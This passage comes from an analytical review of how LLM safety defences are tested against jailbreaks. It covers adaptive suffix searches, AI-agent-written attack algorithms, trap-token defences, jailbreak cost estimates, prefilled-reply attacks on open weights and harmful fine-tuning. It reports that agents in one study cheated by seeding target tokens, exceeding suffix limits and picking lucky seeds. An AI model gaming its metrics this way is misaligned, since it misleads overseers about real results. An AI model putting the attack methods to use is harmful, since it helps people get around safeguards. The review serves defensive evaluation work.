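Fine-tuning seems to have prevented six in seven of the successful attacks when the template was fixed, but it prevented only about three in 80 when the attack was searched for on each model. The fine-tuned model took more than twice as many queries to break, but 37 queries would hardly stop anyone. The apparent improvement was therefore 30 points and the real one 4, a more extreme version of the pattern in the invented example of 60, 5 and 45 successes.

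Even this search missed some attacks. It succeeded in 69% of the 29 prompt-injection scenarios also used in a public contest, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### Distrust of gradients and trust in training on attacks

For image classifiers, gradient searches that took little compute broke defences far more reliably than any person could. Nasr and colleagues think many researchers wrongly expected the same of text. A small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour in ways that a gradient doesn't predict. They describe current gradient attacks as unreliable and recommend attacks that rewrite the text directly. They ran GCG against only one of the twelve defences, a protective prompt added to each request, where it did nearly as well as reinforcement learning (96% versus 98%). Their recommendation therefore rests more on experience and on the compute GCG needs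 than on their own experimental comparison.

"The Attacker Moves Second" is more optimistic about adversarial training. It argues that circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign failed because they were trained on attacks that were weak or prepared in advance. According to the paper, only training against attacks that are optimised as the model trains has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training. This largely agrees with the view that fine-tuning works when attacks are part of the training.

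But the paper's evidence for the remedy it recommends comes from image classifiers. None of the twelve defences was a language model trained to refuse while an optimiser attacked it, as R2D2, CAT and the models from latent adversarial training were, so the paper doesn't test that remedy. Its explanation also fits circuit breakers poorly, because that method doesn't train on attacks. The paper is still strong evidence that three methods of fine-tuning fail against a determined attacker. R2D2's failure against a prompt with worked examples fits the paper's qualification about the kinds of attack used in training.

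### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skilled people a lot of time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate it. *Claudini* (2026) reports an attempt to do so with AI agents. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published attack methods and a fixed amount of compute. The agent wrote a new algorithm that, like GCG, searches for attack prompts, then ran it and tried to improve on the result. It repeated this about 100 times and never wrote attack prompts itself.

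In the practice task, which was unrelated to safety, each program had to find 15 tokens that would make a small model output ten tokens chosen at random. A random target has no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can lower the loss. For comparison, the researchers automatically tuned 25 of the older methods, with 100 trials each. On new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, the average loss was 4.02 for a leading older method with its published settings, 2.45 for the same method after tuning, and 0.26 for the agent's best program.

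They then ran that program on Meta SecAlign 70B. Its 20-token suffix had to make the model reply "Hacked" while the model was working on an ordinary instruction. It succeeded on all 50 instructions, compared with 82% for the best of the tuned older methods. On the smaller 8B version it succeeded 84% of the time, and a program by another agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%. In a separate experiment, the agents' programs also beat all the older methods against a safety classifier.

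These are gradient searches, so the results are evidence against a general distrust of gradient attacks on text. Published gradient attacks may be unreliable partly because nobody tuned them properly. Many papers run GCG with its default settings, get a low ASR and conclude that a model is robust, but the low ASR may partly reflect poor tuning.

The 100% applies to a model that had never been trained against this kind of search. *Claudini* calls Meta SecAlign adversarially trained, but Nasr and colleagues describe its training data as template injections, which are much easier to resist than an optimised suffix. The task also required only one word of output, whereas breaking a refusal requires a whole harmful answer.

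Most of the agents' progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings, and their newer ideas were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again. When Claude started with GCG alone, its best training loss was 2.12, against 0.12 with the full library. The agents also cheated at times. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, noticed that it could put the target tokens into the starting suffix. This gave an excellent score on the practice task but a worse attack on Meta SecAlign than the tuned older methods. In another run, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and picking lucky random seeds.

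*Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand attacks by such agents. That seems reasonable, because with agents, a lack of expert time is no longer an excuse for skipping strong attacks. But such attacks don't yet replace studying the defence. The program that broke Meta SecAlign was a better general-purpose search, and no agent had studied Meta SecAlign the way Tramèr and colleagues studied each image defence.

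### Fine-tuning a model to mislead the search

A recent defence sets out to make the attacker's search go wrong. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, choose 100 "trap" tokens that hardly ever occur in ordinary text, then fine-tune a model so that suffix searches drift towards them. Let $S$ be a random suffix, $S'$ the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap token, and $\mathcal L$ the loss that GCG tries to lower. Two of the terms in the training objective are

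$$\big(\mathcal L(S')-\mathcal L(S)+0.42\big)_+\qquad\text{and}\qquad\big(2-\mathcal L(S')\big)_+,$$

where the subscript $+$ means that negative values count as zero. The term on the left makes the trap suffix look better to the attacker than the suffix without the trap. The term on the right keeps the trap suffix's loss high enough that it shouldn't produce a harmful answer. Another term makes the gradients favour trap tokens. The last one teaches the model to answer trap suffixes with something harmless that contains no apology, so that an attack which stops when the apologies disappear will stop too early.

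This amounts to deliberate gradient masking, since the training makes the model's gradients point the wrong way. As a second line of defence, the suffix of any attack that still succeeds will probably contain a trap token that the provider can recognise.

Du and colleagues ran five suffix attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B, using 100 requests per model. Each figure below is an average across the three models. Probe is a faster version of GCG, and the random search is by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. "Relaxed GCG" is the method from *Guiding not Forcing*, which removes GCG's unnecessary constraints on the reply. The Snare paper calls it "Transfer", although it can also attack a model directly.

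| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with Snare | ASR with Snare, leaving out traced attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| AutoDAN | 46.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Probe | 30.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Relaxed GCG | 69.3% | 30.3% | 0.0% |
| Random search | 85.3% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| All five | 53.3% | 8.3% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline is that Snare lowers the ASR from 0.53 to 0.01. That 0.01 uses an unusual definition. If $J_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ obtains a harmful answer and $\Phi_i$ is the share of trap tokens in its prompt, the paper defines

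$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[J_i=1\ \text{and}\ \Phi_i\le\alpha\big],$$

with the threshold $\alpha$ set to zero. A harmful answer therefore doesn't count if the prompt contains even one trap token. Of 1,500 attempts, 124 obtained a harmful answer, and the headline leaves out 109 of them. The attacker has the harmful answer in all 124 cases. Tracing can help a provider to block a prompt or ban a user, but that is a filter on prompts, and it has no bearing on whether the model refuses.

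For the same reason, the 0.01 isn't comparable with the ASRs of the twelve other defences in the paper, or with any other ASR for refusal. The paper compares it with 0.10 for Gradient Cuff, the best of the other defences that don't need a separate guard model. Snare's rate is 0.08 when counted in the ordinary way, so most of its apparent lead comes from the definition. Several guard models had true rates of 0.01 or less in the same tests, though they need far more memory.

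Testing a defended model only with suffixes made for the original model can make it look more robust than it is. Du and colleagues took relaxed-GCG suffixes that worked well on each original model and replayed them on its Snare version, where none of them worked. In the main test, however, the same method had an ASR of 30.3%. All 91 of its successful prompts in that test contained a trap token, so the search had very probably run on the Snare models themselves.

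The paper seems to contradict this when it says that suffixes found on the Snare models always fail on those same models. The most likely explanation is that the transfer test also leaves out traced attacks, in which case 91 successes would appear as zero. The zero for suffixes from the original models might then leave out a few traced successes too, though those suffixes had no particular reason to contain trap tokens.

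### Snare's own adaptive tests

Du and colleagues tested attackers who know about the traps. They made GCG avoid between 20% and 100% of the trap tokens, or penalised it for using them. They also allowed up to 4,000 steps for an attacker who knew all the traps. The attack success rate was zero in every test. When the attacker knew every trap, only 1% of the final prompts contained one, so in that case GCG itself failed, rather than being caught by tracing.

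But all these tests used GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B, where GCG had no untraced successes to begin with. Relaxed GCG was the obvious attack to adapt, because its raw success rate was ten times GCG's. Without trap tokens, it might lose most of its 91 successes, or it might keep most of them and leave no trace. Snare's usefulness depends on which of these would happen, and the paper doesn't test it.

The searches were also small. The paper's GCG tests 64 suffixes per step, while the standard version tests 512. If the adaptive tests kept that setting, the longest one tested 256,000 suffixes, as many as one ordinary GCG run. Its average loss fell from 1.19 at 1,000 steps to 0.95 at 4,000 and was still falling when it ended. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to continue until more steps stop helping. The random search had only five iterations per attempt, yet it succeeded slightly more often than GCG,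 with 15 successes against 9 in 300. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of masking, although a difference this small could be chance.

AutoDAN fails for a simpler reason. It stops as soon as the reply contains no refusal phrase, and Snare trains the model to give harmless replies without such phrases. On Qwen and Llama, every success AutoDAN reported was false. An attacker could fix this by checking the reply with a proper judge before stopping. Du and colleagues use AutoDAN to show that Snare is better than ordinary refusal training on the same requests. AutoDAN's ASR on Qwen was 62% after ordinary training and 0% after Snare. The comparison is biased towards Snare because only Snare exploits AutoDAN's stopping rule.

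Two stronger tests would draw on what is known about masked gradients. An attacker could take gradients from the original model and use the Snare model only to compute each candidate's true loss. Alternatively, the attacker could start with a suffix optimized for the original model and update it on successive sets of weights between the original and Snare models, as Checkpoint-GCG does. If Snare works mainly by surrounding the usual starting points with traps, either approach might avoid them.

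Some of Snare's effect doesn't depend on misleading a search. Handwritten jailbreaks, which involve no search, succeeded 38% of the time on the unprotected models and 4% on the Snare versions. PAIR's success rate fell from 17% to 6%, though with only three parallel attempts of three rounds each. These figures include every harmful answer, because the designers apply tracing only to suffixes. The training evidently also makes the models refuse more. How much of that is needless refusal is unclear, since the paper measures usefulness with three multiple-choice tests, which a model can do well on while refusing harmless requests.

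## Which attackers open and closed models face

CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) defines a closed model as one that people reach only through its developer's own chatbot or API. Anyone, including an attacker, can download an open-weight model's weights and read them, run GCG on them or change them. People who disagree about transfer and white-box tests often have different attackers in mind.

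### The price of breaking a closed model

An attacker pays for every attempt on a closed model, so the cost of breaking it is one measure of its robustness. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it cost in July 2026 to break four companies' flagship models. FAR.AI, which ran the tests, sent every model the same prompts through its maker's API. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. The team called a jailbreak universal if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

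The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random prompts and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, and moved on to the larger sets only if the combination worked on at least half.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of a random find (US dollars) |
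|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The team ran the two winners, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a lower reasoning setting in the first round. This slight difference in conditions did not help them, because a lower setting usually makes a model easier to break. Expertise made a large difference on the other two models. On Grok, about 6% of random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, although the expert had not tailored them to any model.

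The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which implies a total of roughly 3,700 dollars for Grok and 5,000 for Gemini. This treats 63 variants of a few tricks as 63 discoveries. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one:

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_{v}w_v}\cdot R.$$

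Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each jailbreak on eight requests, and a share $\bar s$ of the jailbreaks do well enough to get a full test on 103 requests. The pool contains $|V|$ jailbreaks, and jailbreak $v$ passes both stages with probability $w_v$, so the fraction is the number of jailbreaks the attacker expects to try. The factor $R$ is at least 1 and grows when the successful jailbreaks resemble one another.

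By this estimate, breaking Grok costs 102 to 206 dollars in the four domains where random search found a universal jailbreak, and breaking Gemini costs 307 to 581. The models rank in the same order as before, but Gemini now exceeds the "under $300" that FAR.AI announced for both. The order of the domains does change. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber is Grok's weakest domain at 24 dollars, while under the stricter estimate it is the most expensive of the four. The announcement also describes a 58-dollar attack that worked in every domain tested, but random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any model.

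The judge may partly explain the result for biology. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. If those errors fell evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. The errors can't be quite that even, because ten expert combinations passed the threshold for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Judge error is a less likely explanation for the two models that withstood the attacks, because human readers found no jailbreaks in 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models.

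FAR.AI estimates that breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000. This is a statistical lower bound, which assumes that a universal jailbreak exists but was too rare for the test to find, and that the attacker uses the same toolkit. The same bound applies to Grok and Gemini on biology, so it depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the model. Finding no successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The toolkit can produce over 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could work.

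An attack from outside the toolkit might also cost much less. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the model's replies, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard therefore gives a good idea of what a moderately determined user can do with known techniques, but it doesn't show how Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would fare against an attacker like the one Nasr and colleagues trained.

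### Refusal and filters in the same score

The companies also run filters and monitors around their models, and the leaderboard tests everything together. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the model would give it and the filters miss it:

$$P(\text{harmful answer})=P(\text{model complies})\times P(\text{filters miss it}\mid\text{model complies}).$$

For a universal jailbreak, the left side is at least 0.75, so both factors on the right must be at least 0.75. Refusal training on Grok and Gemini therefore failed on at least three quarters of the requests in the relevant domain, and any filters missed at least three quarters of the answers.

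The same reasoning doesn't work for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because one small factor is enough to make a score low. The model might refuse nearly everything, or it might comply nearly every time while a filter catches the answers. Timm and colleagues think the strongest results come from more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Filters therefore probably explain much of the low scores, but the team did not measure how much.

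Comparing versions of a model has the same problem. The ten biology jailbreaks that had worked on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Its developer might have retrained the model or added a filter for biology. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index can't separate the effects of training and filtering for closed models either.

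The companies could settle the question by running the same prompts with the filters off, or by reporting which layer of defense stopped each one. Without this information, the leaderboard helps show which product is harder to misuse but is weak evidence about whose safety fine-tuning is better.

### Control over an open model's reply

Someone who runs their own copy of a model can leave out the filters. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls no longer apply once the weights are public. In the equation above, the probability that filters miss a harmful answer becomes 1, so the model's refusal is the only remaining safeguard.

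Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested it for FAR.AI in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the opening of its reply themselves, using the same short text for every request, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The attack worked in every threat domain they tested.

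A test with plain requests would have ranked this model among the safest. Its refusals evidently depend on the model generating the start of its own reply, a dependence Qi, Panda and colleagues had found in Llama-2-7B-Chat two years earlier. Anyone running the weights can write that start themselves. Struppek and colleagues noted about DeepSeek-V4-Pro that people with little skill can reuse a fixed attack text on many requests.

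The attack uses a fixed text, so it needs no gradients or search. An attacker who can succeed almost every time with that text has no reason to pay for a GCG run, which would be very expensive on a model with Kimi's three trillion parameters. A failed GCG search on an open model therefore shows little about the danger from real attackers, who will use whatever is easiest.

Moonshot could try training the model to recover from harmful openings, which worked well on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but anyone with the weights could undo that training with further training.

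### Retraining an open model

An attacker who retrains a model on harmful examples no longer needs a jailbreak, because the model answers plain requests. CTC Sentinel discusses terrorist misuse of "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models with their refusals removed. A model could resist every known prompt attack at release and still become just as harmful once people change its weights.

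Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. They re-examined two defences whose designers had claimed they were durable, and found that small changes to the test could reverse the result.

Representation Noising (RepNoise) pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the attack with the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples. They ran it five times, and at two of the learning rates the worst run made the model almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat without the defence. The published result was within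 the range of these runs, but it came from one fixed order of the examples. An attacker can try several orders and keep the most harmful model.

Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates retraining attacks during the model's training. Its designers claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but it failed when Qi, Wei and colleagues changed the random seed. They tested TAR with multiple-choice questions about weapons, so this result concerns whether the model regains dangerous knowledge, not whether it refuses. Different training software, slightly different settings or a new prompt format could also make these defences look much weaker.

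Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, asked what happens if the attacker trains for longer. They surveyed fifteen defences and found that each relies on some limit on the attacker, such as a small change to the weights or a short period of training. They then tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at its release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used the same harmful fine-tuning against every defence, so an adaptive attacker, who tailors the attack to a particular defence, might do better.

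All 72 cases showed a rise, but the smallest was only 0.022, and the individual results vary a lot. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model defended with Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393, and its score on general tests also rose.

In other runs the attacker damaged the model. With a defence called VAA, Qwen3-8B ended at a harmfulness of 0.241, but its score on the general tests fell from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly what guessing would give. VAA also produced the one clear success, on Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defended model was much less capable even before the attack, scoring only 0.425 on the general tests against 0.664 for the undefended version. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with only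 one random seed, and the RepNoise result shows that another seed might have done more harm.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests a newer defence, PATCHER, more broadly, using attacks that change the training settings and the loss. The paper describes PATCHER as well suited to cases where a limited share of the fine-tuning data is harmful. That is a realistic limit for a customer of a company's fine-tuning service, but someone who holds the weights can train on nothing but harmful examples.

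Qi, Wei and colleagues suggest that designers of safeguards state their claims the way safe makers do. A TL-15 safe, for example, is rated to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model's developer could name the kinds of retraining and the amount of computing that its safeguards withstand, and *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tests for such claims. The comparison is limited because someone who has downloaded a model, unlike a burglar who must leave before somebody comes, can work on it for as long as they like and then give the result away.

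### Leaving out the dangerous skill

If refusals may not survive an attack, a developer can try to limit the dangerous help the model is able to give, because a jailbreak can't extract a skill the model doesn't have. Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping its general coding skills, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

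Despite the removal, the model doesn't seem to be far behind the frontier. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that the model did about as well at attacking three simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. In an earlier test published by NIST, the US standards agency, its predecessor Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the most capable US models completed 28.5.

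Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks, although it had refused nearly all of FAR.AI's plain requests. The purpose of a plain request for help with a cyberattack is explicit, while a model working through a simulated network mostly sees a series of technical problems. A low rate of compliance with plain requests therefore doesn't reliably predict what a model will do as an agent, even when nobody has attacked its safeguards.

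### A private model with a public parent

For about a week and a half, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were unpublished, but the weights of the model it was built on were public. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported at its launch that Moonshot had made it by further training that public model, Kimi K3. When a company fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private, the new model stays in this position permanently.

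An attacker has full access to the public parent but can only send prompts to the private model. Replaying ordinary GCG suffixes is too weak a test of this threat, since prompts designed to transfer worked more than three times as often in experiments by Tan, Wen and colleagues. A white-box attack on the private model requires access the attacker doesn't have unless its weights leak. The tester should use the actual parent to develop attacks designed to transfer, then improve them using the private model's replies.

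Someone who only wants harmful text may not bother attacking a company's private fine-tuned model, since they can retrain its public parent instead. They have a reason to attack the private model if it is more capable than its parent or can use the company's tools and data. A company that only fine-tunes a public model to answer in its house style adds little danger, however badly the model does on a transfer test.

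Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. *Illusory Safety* (2025), another FAR.AI study, found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open DeepSeek model were vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Those models are old now, but any provider that sells fine-tuning should test, with its own checks switched on, whether customers can use it to remove refusals.

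| Model | What the attacker can do | Tests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Send prompts and read replies, with filters in place | Known jailbreaks in many combinations, and black-box searches that adapt to the replies |
| Closed, with a public parent | The same, plus anything at all to the parent | The tests for a closed model, and attacks built on the parent to transfer |
| Open weights | Control the whole text, read the weights and change them | Prefilled replies, white-box attacks, and retraining that continues until more steps stop helping |

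White-box attacks can still help the developer of a closed model find weaknesses before anyone else finds them by trial and error. The results don't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed, so it would be unfair to compare them with an open model's prefilling score.

Developers also need to test for the access people will have later. Moonshot could still change Kimi K3.1 Pro in the days between its launch and the release of its weights. A company that plans to release a model's weights should run the tests for open weights during that time.
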